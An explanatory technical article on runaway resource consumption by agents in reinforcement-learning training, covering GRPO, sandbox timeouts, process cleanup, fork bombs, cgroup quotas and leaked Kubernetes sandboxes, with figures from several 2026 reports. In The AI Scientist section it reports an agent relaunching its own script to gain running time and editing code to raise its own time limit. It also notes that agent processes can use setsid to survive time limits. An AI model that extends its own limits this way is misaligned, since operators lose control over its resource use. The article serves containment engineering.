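# Runaway compute, process and spending consumption by agents during reinforcement learning

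## How agents in training use computing resources

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind good scores more likely. A model that only answers questions produces text, while a language-model agent also writes shell commands that run on a real machine. Most of these commands finish quickly, but a few never finish, start endless copies of themselves, fill a disk, or run up a bill. Engineers call this runaway consumption and guard against it with time limits, resource quotas and spending caps. These limits also affect training, because when one cuts an attempt short, engineers must either score the attempt or exclude it.

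### One coding episode

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the cycle as Amazon runs it for coding agents. A task has four parts: an issue (a written description of a bug or missing feature), a code repository at the commit where the issue is still open, a set of tests, and a task image (a packaged file system with the libraries and tools the repository needs). The trainer is the software that collects scored episodes and updates the model. It uses the task image to create a sandbox, the container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run.

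The model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The policy writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the policy reads that output before writing the next command. Files, installed packages and background processes persist between commands, so a server that the agent starts in its third turn is still running in its thirtieth. One attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the end, is called an episode or rollout.

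When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, opens a second sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. The test result becomes the reward, and the trainer deletes both sandboxes. The second sandbox keeps leftovers from the first from affecting the tests, but it still runs code that the model wrote, so a patch with an endless loop can also hang the grading. Google's tutorial *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* gives complete code for a simplified version of this cycle in a single script. The model writes one shell script, a sandbox runs it for at most 60 seconds, and the reward is 1.0 for a clean exit, 0.1 for a failed one and 0 if the model produced no shell script.

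Both setups turn rewards into updates with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Some older methods train a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without one. The policy attempts the same task several times (eight in Amazon's runs, four in Google's tutorial), and the group serves as its own yardstick. Each attempt *i* with reward rᵢ gets an advantage, which *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) writes as

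Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The denominator is also zero, so some versions, such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), add a small constant to it. Since every advantage depends on the group mean, a process that ruins one attempt also changes the advantages of the other seven.

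### Three things to run out of

An agent uses three separate kinds of resources during an episode. Its commands use sandbox resources, which are the processor time, memory, disk space and process slots of the machine that runs them. Model inference uses GPU time to generate each turn. Commands that call paid outside services also incur charges from the providers.

An agent can use too much of one computing resource without using much of the others. An endless command keeps using processor time while the policy waits for the output and generates nothing. A policy that sends the same trivial command hundreds of times uses a lot of inference but little processor time for the commands. In ordinary operation, inference takes most of the time. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured four models in sandboxes and found that command execution took 1.9 to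 3.5% of the total time.

The supplies also have different limits. A sandbox cannot use more processors than its machine has, and inference stops when the token budget runs out, which was 16,384 tokens after the prompt in most of Amazon's runs. Charges from outside services have no such physical limit, but an agent can only incur them with a network route out of the sandbox and, usually, a credential that the provider accepts. Google warns that code in a sandbox can get a credential by querying the cloud's metadata server, an internal address that issues access tokens to programs, and the tutorial blocks that address. Yan and colleagues report that sandboxes in two of their four training campaigns lacked such a block, though they deliberately did not test what the tokens would have given access to.

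### What counts as runaway consumption

Runaway consumption is resource use that continues or grows beyond what the task needs and that the agent does not stop.

Compiling a large project can occupy every core for half an hour without printing anything. The build is not a runaway process, even though it can look like one from outside, because the task needs it. Elapsed time is a poor way to identify runaways. At Amazon, a default limit of 300 seconds cut off test runs for solutions that engineers already knew were correct. Those solutions passed when Yan and colleagues graded them again with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

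An agent can use a lot of storage simply by running a command that never stops printing. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026), a report on the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an agent that ran the Unix command `yes`, which prints the letter "y" repeatedly until it is stopped. The platform records command output so that users can fetch it later, and the record grew to tens of gigabytes.

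A forgotten server is harder to classify. An agent starts a web server to check a page, sees that the page loads, and moves on, leaving the server running. The server's memory use stays flat and it uses almost no processor time. As long as the agent may still query the server, it is part of the task. After the last query, it uses resources the task no longer needs, and it meets the definition because that use is "continuing", even though it isn't growing. The harm is usually slight and ends when the sandbox is deleted, if it is deleted.

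A runaway process uses more computing resources than the agent's task needs. A demanding task can also use a lot, since an agent tuning a database may legitimately need ten cores for hours. In an outside attack, someone or something other than the agent starts the process, but it can look identical to a runaway on a monitor. Yan and colleagues found in a live check that an unrelated program on their cluster could run commands inside the training sandboxes, so it could have started a load that the policy did not cause. They now require a separate access token for each sandbox.

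Runaway processes are not always the agent's fault. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, traced unusually high processor use on an evaluation cluster to a terminal program, tmux, that kept one core 96.6% busy in each agent container. The cause was a bug in gVisor, the software layer that isolates the containers, and use fell to zero after the fix. This case meets the definition of runaway consumption, but penalising the episode for it would make no sense. A trainer that sees only processor use cannot tell that the agent was not at fault.

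### Rare accidents at training scale

Agents in training run far more commands than a human developer does, and nobody is at the keyboard to stop a command that goes wrong. A developer who types a hundred commands a day would encounter a one-in-a-million accident about once every 27 years, and would probably notice it and press Ctrl-C. In contrast, one scale unit of DSec, a cluster of nearly 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

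As an illustration, assume that each of those sandboxes runs 30 commands and that one command in a million runs away:

3,000,000 sandboxes × 30 commands × 1/1,000,000 = 90 runaways a day

That is one every 16 minutes. Only the first number is a measurement. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues publish a rate of runaway commands, and the estimate is directly proportional to the rate assumed. The daily total also includes evaluation runs, and some sandboxes may not hold an agent. At Amazon, 122 training runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, but about 60% of them only graded finished patches. Applying the same assumptions to the remaining 1.24 million gives two or three runaways a day.

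Stalls, counted more broadly, are far more frequent than one in a million. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that sandboxes failed to answer a coding agent in time 0.83 times per episode in ordinary Docker containers and 0.34 times in a lighter sandbox. A difference that large suggests that the infrastructure causes many of these failures, so the figures don't measure how often commands run away. Still, a trainer encounters unresponsive sandboxes constantly and has to work out which ones are due to runaway commands.

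The worked example is probably also wrong to assume that endless commands occur at an even pace. A single DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, and GRPO has the same policy attempt each task several times in parallel. If a task makes an endless command likely, several attempts will probably issue it at about the same time. The rate of endless commands may also change as each update changes the policy.

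### How one runaway reaches other sandboxes

Ninety incidents a day would matter much less if each sandbox had a machine to itself. That would be wasteful, since a sandbox sits nearly idle while the model writes its next turn. In the simplest case, described in *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), two sandboxes each need one processor every other second. Giving each its own processor leaves half the capacity unused, but one processor can serve both if their busy seconds alternate. Overcommit extends this sharing to many sandboxes. The operator promises them more resources in total than the machine has, and counts on few of them using their full share at once.

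DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, checks how much capacity a machine has free at that moment before placing a new sandbox on it. The sandboxes on a machine can together be promised more capacity than it has. This usually works because most sandboxes use little of what they request. In measurements from early 2026, about 90% averaged no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers stably on one machine, although the peak in a one-day sample from a single machine was 1,048.

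DSec's machines have about 190 cores each, so at the higher figure of 3,200 containers per machine, each container has about 0.06 of a core on average. The sample session in the DSec report requests four cores. A runaway process that keeps all four busy uses the average share of nearly 70 containers.

The median agent container lasts 17.4 minutes, but the longest-lived 1% last more than three hours. Some tasks need hours, so age alone does not identify a runaway.

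Heavy computing use by one program slows others on the same machine. Huang and colleagues ran a chess-playing agent, which has limited time for each move, alongside background work that took up half of a machine. With no measures to protect the agent, each of its steps took 45.2% longer. They then gave the background work the lowest priority and kept it off the processor cores that the agent was using, which reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. Part of the remaining delay occurred because the agent and the background work still shared memory bandwidth and processor cache.

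Slowness matters most where the reward depends on speed. Some tasks ask an agent to make a program faster and score it by measured running time. If the sandbox is supposed to have ten cores but gets only six, the measured time depends partly on what else is running on the machine. Li and colleagues compared final rewards on such tasks with and without overcommit, and found that some were higher with overcommit and others lower. They did not study runaways in particular, but a runaway causes the same shortage, so it can change the reward, and therefore the training, of a policy whose own episode ran normally.

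An agent can cause damage without consuming many resources. On DSec, an agent searched the whole file system with `grep`, a text-search command. The search read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system that containers on the same system share. This accident was not runaway consumption, and a limit on processor time or memory would not have prevented it.

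Amazon's sandbox service, Sandman, instead reserves the full processor and memory allotment for every sandbox, so a busy loop in one sandbox cannot take cores reserved for another. This limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. One machine type holds 21 at the usual allotment of two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. Most of the reserved capacity sits idle. Sandboxes in two campaigns spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model, and a separate sample of 198 sandboxes used 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had requested.

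Yan and colleagues can afford to reserve resources because they estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Their estimate uses list prices and applies to training, where GPUs both run the model and update it. The proportion can be quite different when serving finished agents to users. Li and colleagues put processors and memory at 16 to 74% of the total cost of running three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the highest share for GPT-6 Luna. Even with reserved resources, sandboxes still share some parts of the system. Amazon's containers run on a common kernel, and when an evaluation job created sandboxes too quickly, it disrupted the service that approves new ones for every job on the cluster.

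A hung episode can be expensive even when its sandbox is cheap, because it can keep GPUs waiting. At the prices Yan and colleagues used, a sandbox's share of a machine, one twenty-first, costs about 23 cents an hour, while one GPU costs about 20 dollars. Their trainer updates the policy only from complete groups of eight attempts, so one hung attempt holds back the other seven, which may have finished long before. Other groups can fill the gap for a while. But in three of the four campaigns, the GPUs that update the policy already spent 65–78% of each step waiting for data, and a hang that delays the next complete group lengthens that wait.

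## Endless commands, background jobs and timeouts

The policy waits for each command's output, so a command that does not return can hang the episode. The hung episode continues to occupy its sandbox and its place in the training run.

### How a command fails to return

The simplest case is an infinite loop, in which a program repeats the same steps because its exit condition never becomes true. For example, a script might wait for a file that no other program will create. The script keeps a processor core busy if it checks constantly, but if it sleeps between checks, it uses almost no processor time and looks idle on a monitor.

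Other commands stop and wait for a person to type something. An installer prompts for confirmation, `git commit` without a message opens a text editor, and `python` without a file name opens an interactive prompt. In a sandbox there is no person to respond, so the command waits indefinitely unless the agent's tools let it type into a running program.

A server is supposed to keep running. The command `python -m http.server`, for example, starts a small web server that runs until someone stops it. To use the server, an agent has to start it in the background, usually by adding `&` to the command, so that the shell accepts further commands. This can still fail, because a background server normally inherits the output channel of the command that started it, and a tool that waits for this channel to close will wait as long as the server runs.

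Unfinished multi-line input is a less obvious cause of hanging. A heredoc is shell notation for passing several lines of text to a command. After `cat > notes.txt << END`, the shell treats every following line as text until it reaches a line that contains only `END`. If the policy leaves out that last line, a shell that stays open between commands keeps waiting for more text. Amazon's Sandman keeps one shell open throughout an episode.

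When Yan and colleagues gave an early version of Sandman an unfinished heredoc, it waited 300 seconds and then returned 124, the exit code that conventionally signals a timeout. They then added a check that has bash parse each command without running it. The new version rejected the same kind of input in about 4 milliseconds and returned a shell error, which gives the policy more information than a timeout does. The check adds about 2 milliseconds to each valid command, so preventing one 300-second stall saves as much time as checking 150,000 valid commands takes.

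Commands that endlessly copy themselves or print output also fail to return, but they can exhaust a machine's process slots, memory or disk well before any time limit expires.

### Loops made of commands that finish

An agent can also get stuck in a loop even when every command works. It runs a command, reads the result, and runs the same command again, perhaps until its budget is gone. Each command finishes quickly, so a time limit on individual commands doesn't stop the loop.

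*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for training coding agents, classifies how a model's attempts at 500 test tasks ended at different points in its training. The share of attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4% (from 8 attempts to 27), even as the share of solved tasks rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. The model's training episodes also grew from an average of 46.6 turns to 83.1, which may have left more room for loops.

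Du and colleagues identified these loops with a rule that detects repetition, and they consider this category less reliable than the ones they identified directly from the agent's actions. Repetition is often reasonable. A careful programmer runs the same tests after every edit, and an agent waiting for a long build may check its progress twenty times with identical results.

### Why no general check can find endless programs

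A parser can find an unfinished heredoc without running the command, because the error is in the command's text. But an infinite loop can be valid code, and finding all such loops in advance would require solving the halting problem, which asks whether any given program eventually stops on a given input. No program can solve this for every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

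The proof assumes that such a checker exists and derives a contradiction. Call the checker H. Given a program P and an input, H always outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right. Now use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input:

D(P): if H(P, P) = "halts", loop forever; otherwise, stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

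A checker can work for some programs, and a simple one could flag `while true; do :; done`. In theory, it is also possible to tell whether any program will stop if it runs in a sandbox and receives nothing from outside. The sandbox has finite memory, so the program must eventually either stop or return the machine to an earlier state, which proves that it is looping. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

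A trainer needs to know whether a command will finish within a time limit, and the only method that works for every command is to run it for that long and see. Even a perfect halting checker would not help much, because it would report that a search halts without showing whether it takes a second or ten thousand years.

A timeout makes two kinds of error. It stops some slow commands that would have finished, and it lets every endless command run until the limit. A longer timeout stops fewer of those slow commands but lets the endless ones run longer.

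### Levels of timeout

A command timeout handles a single command that never returns. Its main danger is that a default limit applies when nobody has set one. The 300-second limit that cut off correct solutions at Amazon was Sandman's default for commands, which applied because the grading code had not specified a limit. Sandman now checks the time limit inside the sandbox before grading and does not proceed if the setting is missing.

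A stage timeout covers one part of an episode, such as preparing the sandbox or running the final tests. Du and colleagues prefer separate limits for each stage to one limit for the whole episode, because the stages take such different amounts of time. They measured 3,699 training episodes (times in seconds):

| Stage | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 7.7 | 41.8 | 275.2 |
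| Agent's work | 708.4 | 1,604.3 | 2,801.1 |
| Final tests | 4.1 | 29.6 | 928.5 |

The agent's work takes 91.3% of the average episode, so a single limit for all stages has to allow enough time for it, perhaps an hour. Setup normally takes eight seconds, but a hung setup could then run for the full hour. A separate five-minute limit on setup would stop it 55 minutes earlier and still let about 99% of setups finish. Du and colleagues show a sample task with a longer limit of 1,800 seconds for building the environment, and limits of 3,000 seconds each for the agent's work and the tests.

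Time limits on individual stages are reliable only if each one covers only the work it was meant to cover. In a check of 280 tasks at Amazon, a 120-second limit on sandbox startup also included the time to download the task image, and nine tasks ended without a test result. Engineers can now set this limit separately for each job.

An episode limit, counted in seconds, tokens or turns, stops an agent that keeps repeating short commands. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, trained agents to operate desktop and web applications and gave them a fixed number of steps per task. A step limit doesn't depend on the speed of the machine, so other jobs on the machine can't use up an agent's allowance. However, it doesn't stop a command that hangs within a step, and it doesn't fix the amount of work an agent can do, because a step can contain more than one action. The average number of actions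 per step rose during training from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, which Wang and colleagues attribute to pressure from the step limit.

The last level covers sandboxes that no longer have an agent, for instance because the trainer crashed. DSec, DeepSeek's platform, reclaims idle and abandoned sandboxes, and the sample code that Huang and colleagues provide sets an idle timeout of 300 seconds. This timeout must be longer than the longest wait for the model's next turn, or it will stop sandboxes that agents are still using. A limit on a sandbox's total lifetime avoids this problem but reacts slowly, because some tasks need hours and a limit long enough for those tasks would also let an abandoned sandbox run for hours.

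Amazon also had a timeout for entire training runs, which ended any run that stalled for 100 minutes. It ended ten runs in one incident, which wasted up to 2,351 GPU-hours. Yan and colleagues never established the cause, and a timeout is little help in finding it because it records only that progress stopped.

### Choosing a deadline

The measurements from LEGO-RL make it possible to work through an example. Suppose a trainer starts 1,000 episodes. Ten hang forever, and the other 990 are sound and take as long as the agent's work in the table. Each episode occupies one slot, meaning one of the limited number of episodes that the trainer can run at once. An episode that reaches the deadline has used its slot for that whole time without producing a finished attempt, so

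wasted slot time = (sound episodes cut off + hung episodes) × deadline

| Deadline | Sound episodes cut off | Wasted slot time |
|---|---|---|
| 708 seconds (median) | 495 | 99 hours |
| 1,604 seconds (90th percentile) | 99 | 49 hours |
| 2,801 seconds (99th percentile) | 10 | 15 hours |

The longest deadline wastes the least time, even though each hung episode runs for longer. Short deadlines waste more time here because they cut off so many episodes that were not hung and had already used their slots.

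The result depends on how many episodes hang. If 100 of the 1,000 hang instead of ten, the two longer deadlines waste about 85 hours each. The shorter one still cuts off 81 more sound episodes, so it would be the better choice only if well over 10% of episodes hung. Real rates are probably lower. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of episodes from training because of timeouts and setup failures combined, depending on the agent software.

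Whether the deadline should be even longer is less clear. Doubling it to 5,602 seconds would let at most ten more sound episodes finish and would increase the time lost to hung ones from about 8 hours to 16. The right choice depends on how long the slowest 1% would take, which cannot be measured under a time limit that cuts them off. An episode that needs two hours but hits a 3,000-second limit is recorded as 3,000 seconds. The sample task limits the agent's work to exactly 3,000 seconds, just above the measured 99th percentile. If the same limit applied to the measured episodes, the slowest ones could need more time than was recorded.

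A timeout late in an episode can also waste the work that came before it. Suppose the final tests hang in ten of the 1,000 episodes. A 30-second limit would waste about 1 hour of test time, and a 929-second limit about 5. But the shorter limit would also cut off the tests of 99 sound episodes, after the agent had spent an average of 840 seconds on each. Including that work, the shorter limit wastes about 24 hours in total and the longer one about 7. A trainer that keeps the finished patch can avoid most of this loss by rerunning the tests with a longer limit.

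These sums leave out the delay to other episodes. If the trainer waits for a whole batch to finish before starting the next, one slow episode can leave many slots idle. When Du and colleagues ran episodes this way to select training tasks, the work stalled at the end of a batch 31 times, for a median of 38.7 minutes and a maximum of 135.9 minutes. Their training runs start a new episode whenever a slot becomes free, which removes most of this delay and makes a long deadline more practical.

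The calculations also count all sound episodes as equally valuable. But a deadline cuts off the longest ones, which may come disproportionately from tasks that need more work. A short deadline can therefore change which tasks the policy learns from.

### What survives a timeout

When a timeout expires, the platform still has to stop the command, which is difficult because a command often starts other programs. A test runner, for example, may start a database and several workers. In Unix systems such as Linux, a program that starts others is their parent, and they are its children. Killing the parent does not kill its children, which keep running under a new parent, usually the first process in the container.

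Unix can also put related processes into a process group, and one signal can kill every member. A child normally joins its parent's group, so killing the group usually stops the command and everything it started. But a process can use the `setsid` command to start a new session, which is a larger unit that contains process groups. This also puts the process in a new group, so a signal to the old group doesn't reach it and it keeps running.

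Early versions of Sandman left up to two child processes running after a command timed out. Some of these processes blocked the sandbox while its health check still passed. Yan and colleagues changed Sandman to kill the command's whole process group and added a check that tries to run an actual command. Later training runs had fewer hangs, although they may have differed from the earlier runs in other ways.

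They also tested the new cleanup in eight scenarios with child processes. Sandman removed everything in seven, but in the eighth, a child process that had started its own session kept running. Sandman can find and kill such a process when it prepares a used grading sandbox for another round of tests, but that reuse is optional. In an ordinary episode, the process can keep running until Sandman deletes the sandbox. The tests ran on a single development machine with chosen inputs, so they show which cases the cleanup handles but not how often agents cause them.

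DSec instead stops the whole process tree when a shell session ends, meaning the shell and all its descendants. (These shell sessions are a DSec feature, not the Unix sessions described above.) Tracing processes through their parents can reach a child that has left its process group. In general, though, this method can miss a process whose parent has already exited, because the system has given it a new parent outside the tree.

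Platforms can't simply kill every background process, because an agent may still be using a server it started earlier. A background job has leaked once no later step needs it, but the process may look the same as it did when it was needed. An agent may use `setsid` to keep a server it needs alive, or to keep work running past a time limit.

If a command times out, the processes it started probably belong to the failed attempt, so killing its process group is a reasonable default. If a command returns normally and leaves a server running, the agent probably intended this. DSec allows several shell sessions in one sandbox, so an agent can run its server in one and its other commands in another. The platform can then end the second session without affecting the server. Once the episode and its grading are over, nothing in the sandbox is needed, so the platform can delete it along with all remaining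 processes, whatever their group or session.

### Sandboxes left behind by timeouts

A timeout can also cause runaway consumption when the request that times out is for a new sandbox. Sandman runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines in units called pods, and each sandbox is one pod. Once Kubernetes has accepted a request for a pod, it continues creating the pod even if the program that requested it has stopped waiting.

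When a worker process in the trainer requests a sandbox and the request times out, the sandbox's pod may still start. If the code that would have deleted the sandbox stopped along with the request, nothing uses or removes the pod, and the worker tries again and creates another. On an overloaded cluster, pods start slowly, so more requests time out, and the abandoned pods add to the load.

In one stress test at Amazon, a job created 13,516 sandboxes for its agents. The job's own manager deleted 7,612. Kubernetes deleted the other 5,904 only when the job ended, through garbage collection, which automatically removes objects whose owner no longer exists. Agents could legitimately have been using up to 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were surplus, enough to fill about 200 machines at Amazon's usual allotment. Yan and colleagues estimate that the failure wasted at most 1,347 GPU-hours. An earlier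 attempt to fix the problem by changing only the timeout had failed.

They later compared how four sandbox systems handle cancelled requests. Each client program started 300 requests and cancelled them at random moments within ten seconds, although some sandboxes were finished before their cancellation came. Sandman left no sandboxes behind after 254 cancellations, and neither did agent-sandbox, an open-source system, after 210. OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. CubeSandbox left sandboxes behind for all 19 of its cancelled requests.

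Sandman's own developers ran the comparison. They acknowledge that they spent more effort tuning Sandman and may not have set up OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox in the best possible way. They ran most configurations only once. They also gave OpenSandbox's sandboxes a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes, so 191 abandoned sandboxes could run for a total of 764 hours. If the default limit worked as intended, the total would be at most 32 hours. The test shows that OpenSandbox did not clean up after these cancellations, but it exaggerates how long the leftover sandboxes would last under default settings.

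Sandman avoids the problem by having another part of the service, the provider, handle cleanup instead of the worker that made the request. If the worker stops waiting, the provider waits for the sandbox to be ready and then deletes it or keeps it for a later request. Kubernetes sometimes returns an error even though it has stored the request, so the provider looks for the sandbox by name before treating it as missing. A request to delete a sandbox can also fail, or its confirmation can get lost, so the provider repeats the request until it receives confirmation.

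Deleting sandboxes too readily also causes damage. Yan and colleagues tried a version that deleted the named sandbox after any error. When two requests used the same name, it deleted someone else's sandbox in all 40 trials. Sandman now gives each request a unique identifier and deletes a sandbox after an error only if the identifier matches. This version left no ownerless sandboxes in 1,000 trials against a simulated Kubernetes service or in 25 trials on a real cluster.

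Repeated stop requests can also overload a service. Before building Sandman, Amazon's team used a managed sandbox service with a limit of 30 stop requests per second. When many sessions ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second, partly because the software tried to stop the same sessions 8 to 13 times. Episodes timed out as a result.

Sandman does not repeat an agent's commands in this way. A command that timed out may already have done part of its work, such as adding lines to a file, and running it again could do that part twice. Sandman's cleanup can also miss sandboxes, because the provider loses its list of sandboxes to delete if it shuts down, and Sandman does not regularly search for sandboxes without an owner. These can stay until the training job ends and Kubernetes removes them, which can take days. Campaign D, the longest of Amazon's four training campaigns, lasted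 more than three days.

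## Fork bombs, full disks and resource quotas

A program that keeps copying itself can use up every process slot on a machine in less than a second, long before a 300-second timeout expires. Platforms therefore also need quotas, which limit how much of a resource a sandbox can hold at once.

### Fork bombs

On Linux, a program creates a new process by calling `fork`, which copies the calling process. A fork bomb is a program that calls `fork` endlessly and whose copies do the same. A shell function that calls itself twice in the background is a fork bomb.

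In the simplest model of a fork bomb, every process makes one copy of itself per round and keeps running, so after n rounds there are 2ⁿ processes. Linux traditionally allows 32,768 processes by default, which is 2¹⁵, so the bomb reaches the limit in 15 rounds, or 0.15 seconds if each round takes 10 milliseconds. Many current systems raise the limit to 4,194,304, or 2²². This is 128 times as high, but the bomb reaches it only seven rounds later. In practice the rounds get slower as the copies compete for the processor.

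A script that starts one copy of itself and waits for it to finish produces a chain of processes rather than doubling their number. An agent could cause this by writing a wrapper called `git` that is supposed to add an option and then run the real `git`. If the shell finds the wrapper first, the wrapper runs itself. At one new process every 10 milliseconds, the chain needs about five and a half minutes to reach 32,768 processes. A 300-second timeout would stop it shortly before that, but would come far too late if the number of processes were doubling.

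Killing the copies one at a time doesn't work either. Suppose a cleanup program kills 10,000 processes a second, or 100 in each 0.01-second round. In each round the bomb adds as many processes as are already running, so the cleanup can reduce their number only while fewer than 100 are running. The bomb passes that number in its seventh round, after 0.07 seconds. Once the process table is full, a surviving copy can fork again whenever the cleanup frees a slot. An engineer who logs in may not be able to list the processes, because the program that lists them needs a slot too.

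### Process limits

A control group is a set of processes that the Linux kernel counts and limits together. Each container normally has its own. A new process starts in its parent's control group. It can leave only if it can write to the kernel's control-group files, which containers normally prevent. A process that starts a new session with `setsid` leaves its process group but stays in its control group.

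`pids.max` limits how many processes and threads a control group can contain. With a limit of 512, the bomb stops growing after nine rounds. The kernel refuses every further `fork`, and the other sandboxes on the machine can still start processes. The platform can then write 1 to `cgroup.kill`, available since Linux 5.14, to make the kernel kill everything in the group, including any copies that appear during the kill. On older kernels, the platform can freeze the whole group before killing it, since a frozen process can't fork.

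Until the platform does this, the sandbox is nearly useless. The agent's shell prints "Resource temporarily unavailable", and the next command probably fails with the same message because it needs a slot in the same full group. The software that runs the agent's commands has the same problem if it runs inside the sandbox, as Sandman's does. A platform can reserve some slots for that software by putting the agent's commands in a smaller control group within the sandbox's own.

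Linux also has an older limit on processes per user, which engineers set with `ulimit -u`. It doesn't apply to the root user, and agents often run as root. Yan and colleagues run model-written code as root in Sandman, and the sample session in the DSec report also runs as root. Both reports describe processor and memory limits for each sandbox. Neither mentions a process limit, though the platforms may have one. Docker and Kubernetes support process limits but don't set one for each container by default.

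A process limit that is too low breaks ordinary work. Many programs start one worker for each processor core they detect, and all of a machine's cores are often visible inside a container limited to four cores' worth of time. On a machine with 192 hardware threads, like the one Huang and colleagues used for their container tests, a test runner may start 192 workers. The kernel also counts threads towards the limit, so one extra thread per worker brings the total to 384. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 would allow this test run, and a fork bomb that doubles each round would reach the higher limit only two rounds later, so there is little reason to set the limit close to normal use.

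Published accounts of training runs do not seem to include a classic fork bomb. Neither the 41 operational incidents that Yan and colleagues list nor the agent failures that Huang and colleagues describe include one. This is only weak evidence that fork bombs don't happen, because Yan and colleagues stress that their list is not exhaustive, and engineers have little reason to write about a fork bomb that a process limit stopped, since it looks like any other failed command.

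*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which studies deployed agents on shared computing clusters, argues that filtering commands by their text is not enough, because an agent can get the same effect through a script, an interpreter or another system call. It recommends enforcing safety checks beneath the agent, at the system boundary. A process limit does this for fork bombs, since the kernel counts processes however they started.

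### The AI Scientist

The best-known case of an agent repeatedly relaunching its own code occurred in a finished system, not during training. In 2024, researchers from the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia presented The AI Scientist, which proposes machine-learning experiments, writes the code for them and runs it. It is a scaffolded agent, meaning that ordinary software calls an existing language model for each step. The experiments did not change the language model's weights.

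*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the developers' account and the code changes. The developers gave the system two hours to run its code. In some cases it added a line to its experiment script that launched the same script again, and the script called itself endlessly and crashed. The line used the Python function `os.system`, which normally waits for the command it starts to finish, so each copy would have stayed in memory while later ones ran. Memory would probably have run out long before process slots did. For example, eight copies using 500 MB each would fill a 4 GB sandbox.

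The developers saw the relaunch as a sneaky way to get more running time. The added line doesn't prove this, since a programmer could write the same line by mistake. The system's response when its code took too long is less ambiguous, because it tried to raise the time limit instead of making the code faster.

The system could attempt this because it could edit the code containing the limit. By contrast, *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a deployed agent that runs studies with human participants, and its coding agent can adjust the timeout for its own code only up to a fixed ceiling. Quotas can also be set outside the agent's control, so that an agent inside a container can read `pids.max` but not change it.

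A third incident, widely quoted from the original report, concerned disk space. The system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the trained model, after every update, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Ten thousand checkpoints of 100 MB each add up to a terabyte, so even a small model and a program that terminates can use this much space, although each save is a normal operation.

### Memory

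Processes, memory, disk space and output all run out in different ways, and the agent gets a different message each time:

| Resource | What grows | What counts it | What happens at the limit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Copies, workers, threads | `pids.max` | The kernel refuses new ones | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Memory | Program data, files in memory-backed folders | `memory.max` | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process | "Killed", exit code 137 |
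| Disk space | Logs, checkpoints, build files | A filesystem quota or a fixed-size disk | Writes fail | "No space left on device" |
| Number of files | Small files and folders | A file-count quota or the filesystem's own maximum | The filesystem refuses new files | "No space left on device" |
| Captured output | Text that commands print | A cap in the platform's software | The software discards further text | Shortened output |

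The setting `memory.max` limits the total memory a control group can use, including file data that the kernel keeps in memory to speed up later reads. When the group reaches the limit, the kernel first discards such data, which usually only slows the group's processes. If that doesn't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group, generally one that uses a lot of memory.

The agent may then see only the word "Killed", with no mention of memory. An agent that doesn't recognise the message may run the same command again and get the same result. The kernel may also kill a process other than the one that caused the shortage, such as a database the agent needs.

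A memory limit can interrupt a fork bomb before the process table fills. Sandman's usual 8 GiB, divided among 32,768 processes, leaves only 256 KiB for each. But the kernel then kills processes one at a time while the others continue to fork, the same race that a cleanup program loses. Setting `memory.oom.group` avoids this by making the kernel kill the whole control group at once. However, the kernel then also kills the agent's shell and servers when a single program uses too much memory.

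Killing processes does not free memory occupied by files. Linux can keep a folder in memory instead of on disk, and its files remain after the program that wrote them is killed. If an agent fills a memory-backed `/tmp` folder until the sandbox reaches its memory limit, the kernel may kill one process after another without solving the problem. A size limit on the folder prevents this, but only if it is well below the sandbox's memory limit. An agent that reaches the size limit gets a "No space left on device" message, which indicates that files are the problem.

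### Disk space and file count

Control groups can limit how fast a sandbox reads and writes, but not how much disk space it occupies. Limiting space requires a separate mechanism, such as a filesystem quota or a fixed-size virtual disk. Kubernetes can instead measure a sandbox's disk use at intervals and remove the sandbox if it exceeds its limit, but this takes effect more slowly. A program that writes 500 MB a second can exceed its limit by 5 GB in a ten-second gap between measurements. The agent then loses the whole sandbox instead of getting an error it could respond to.

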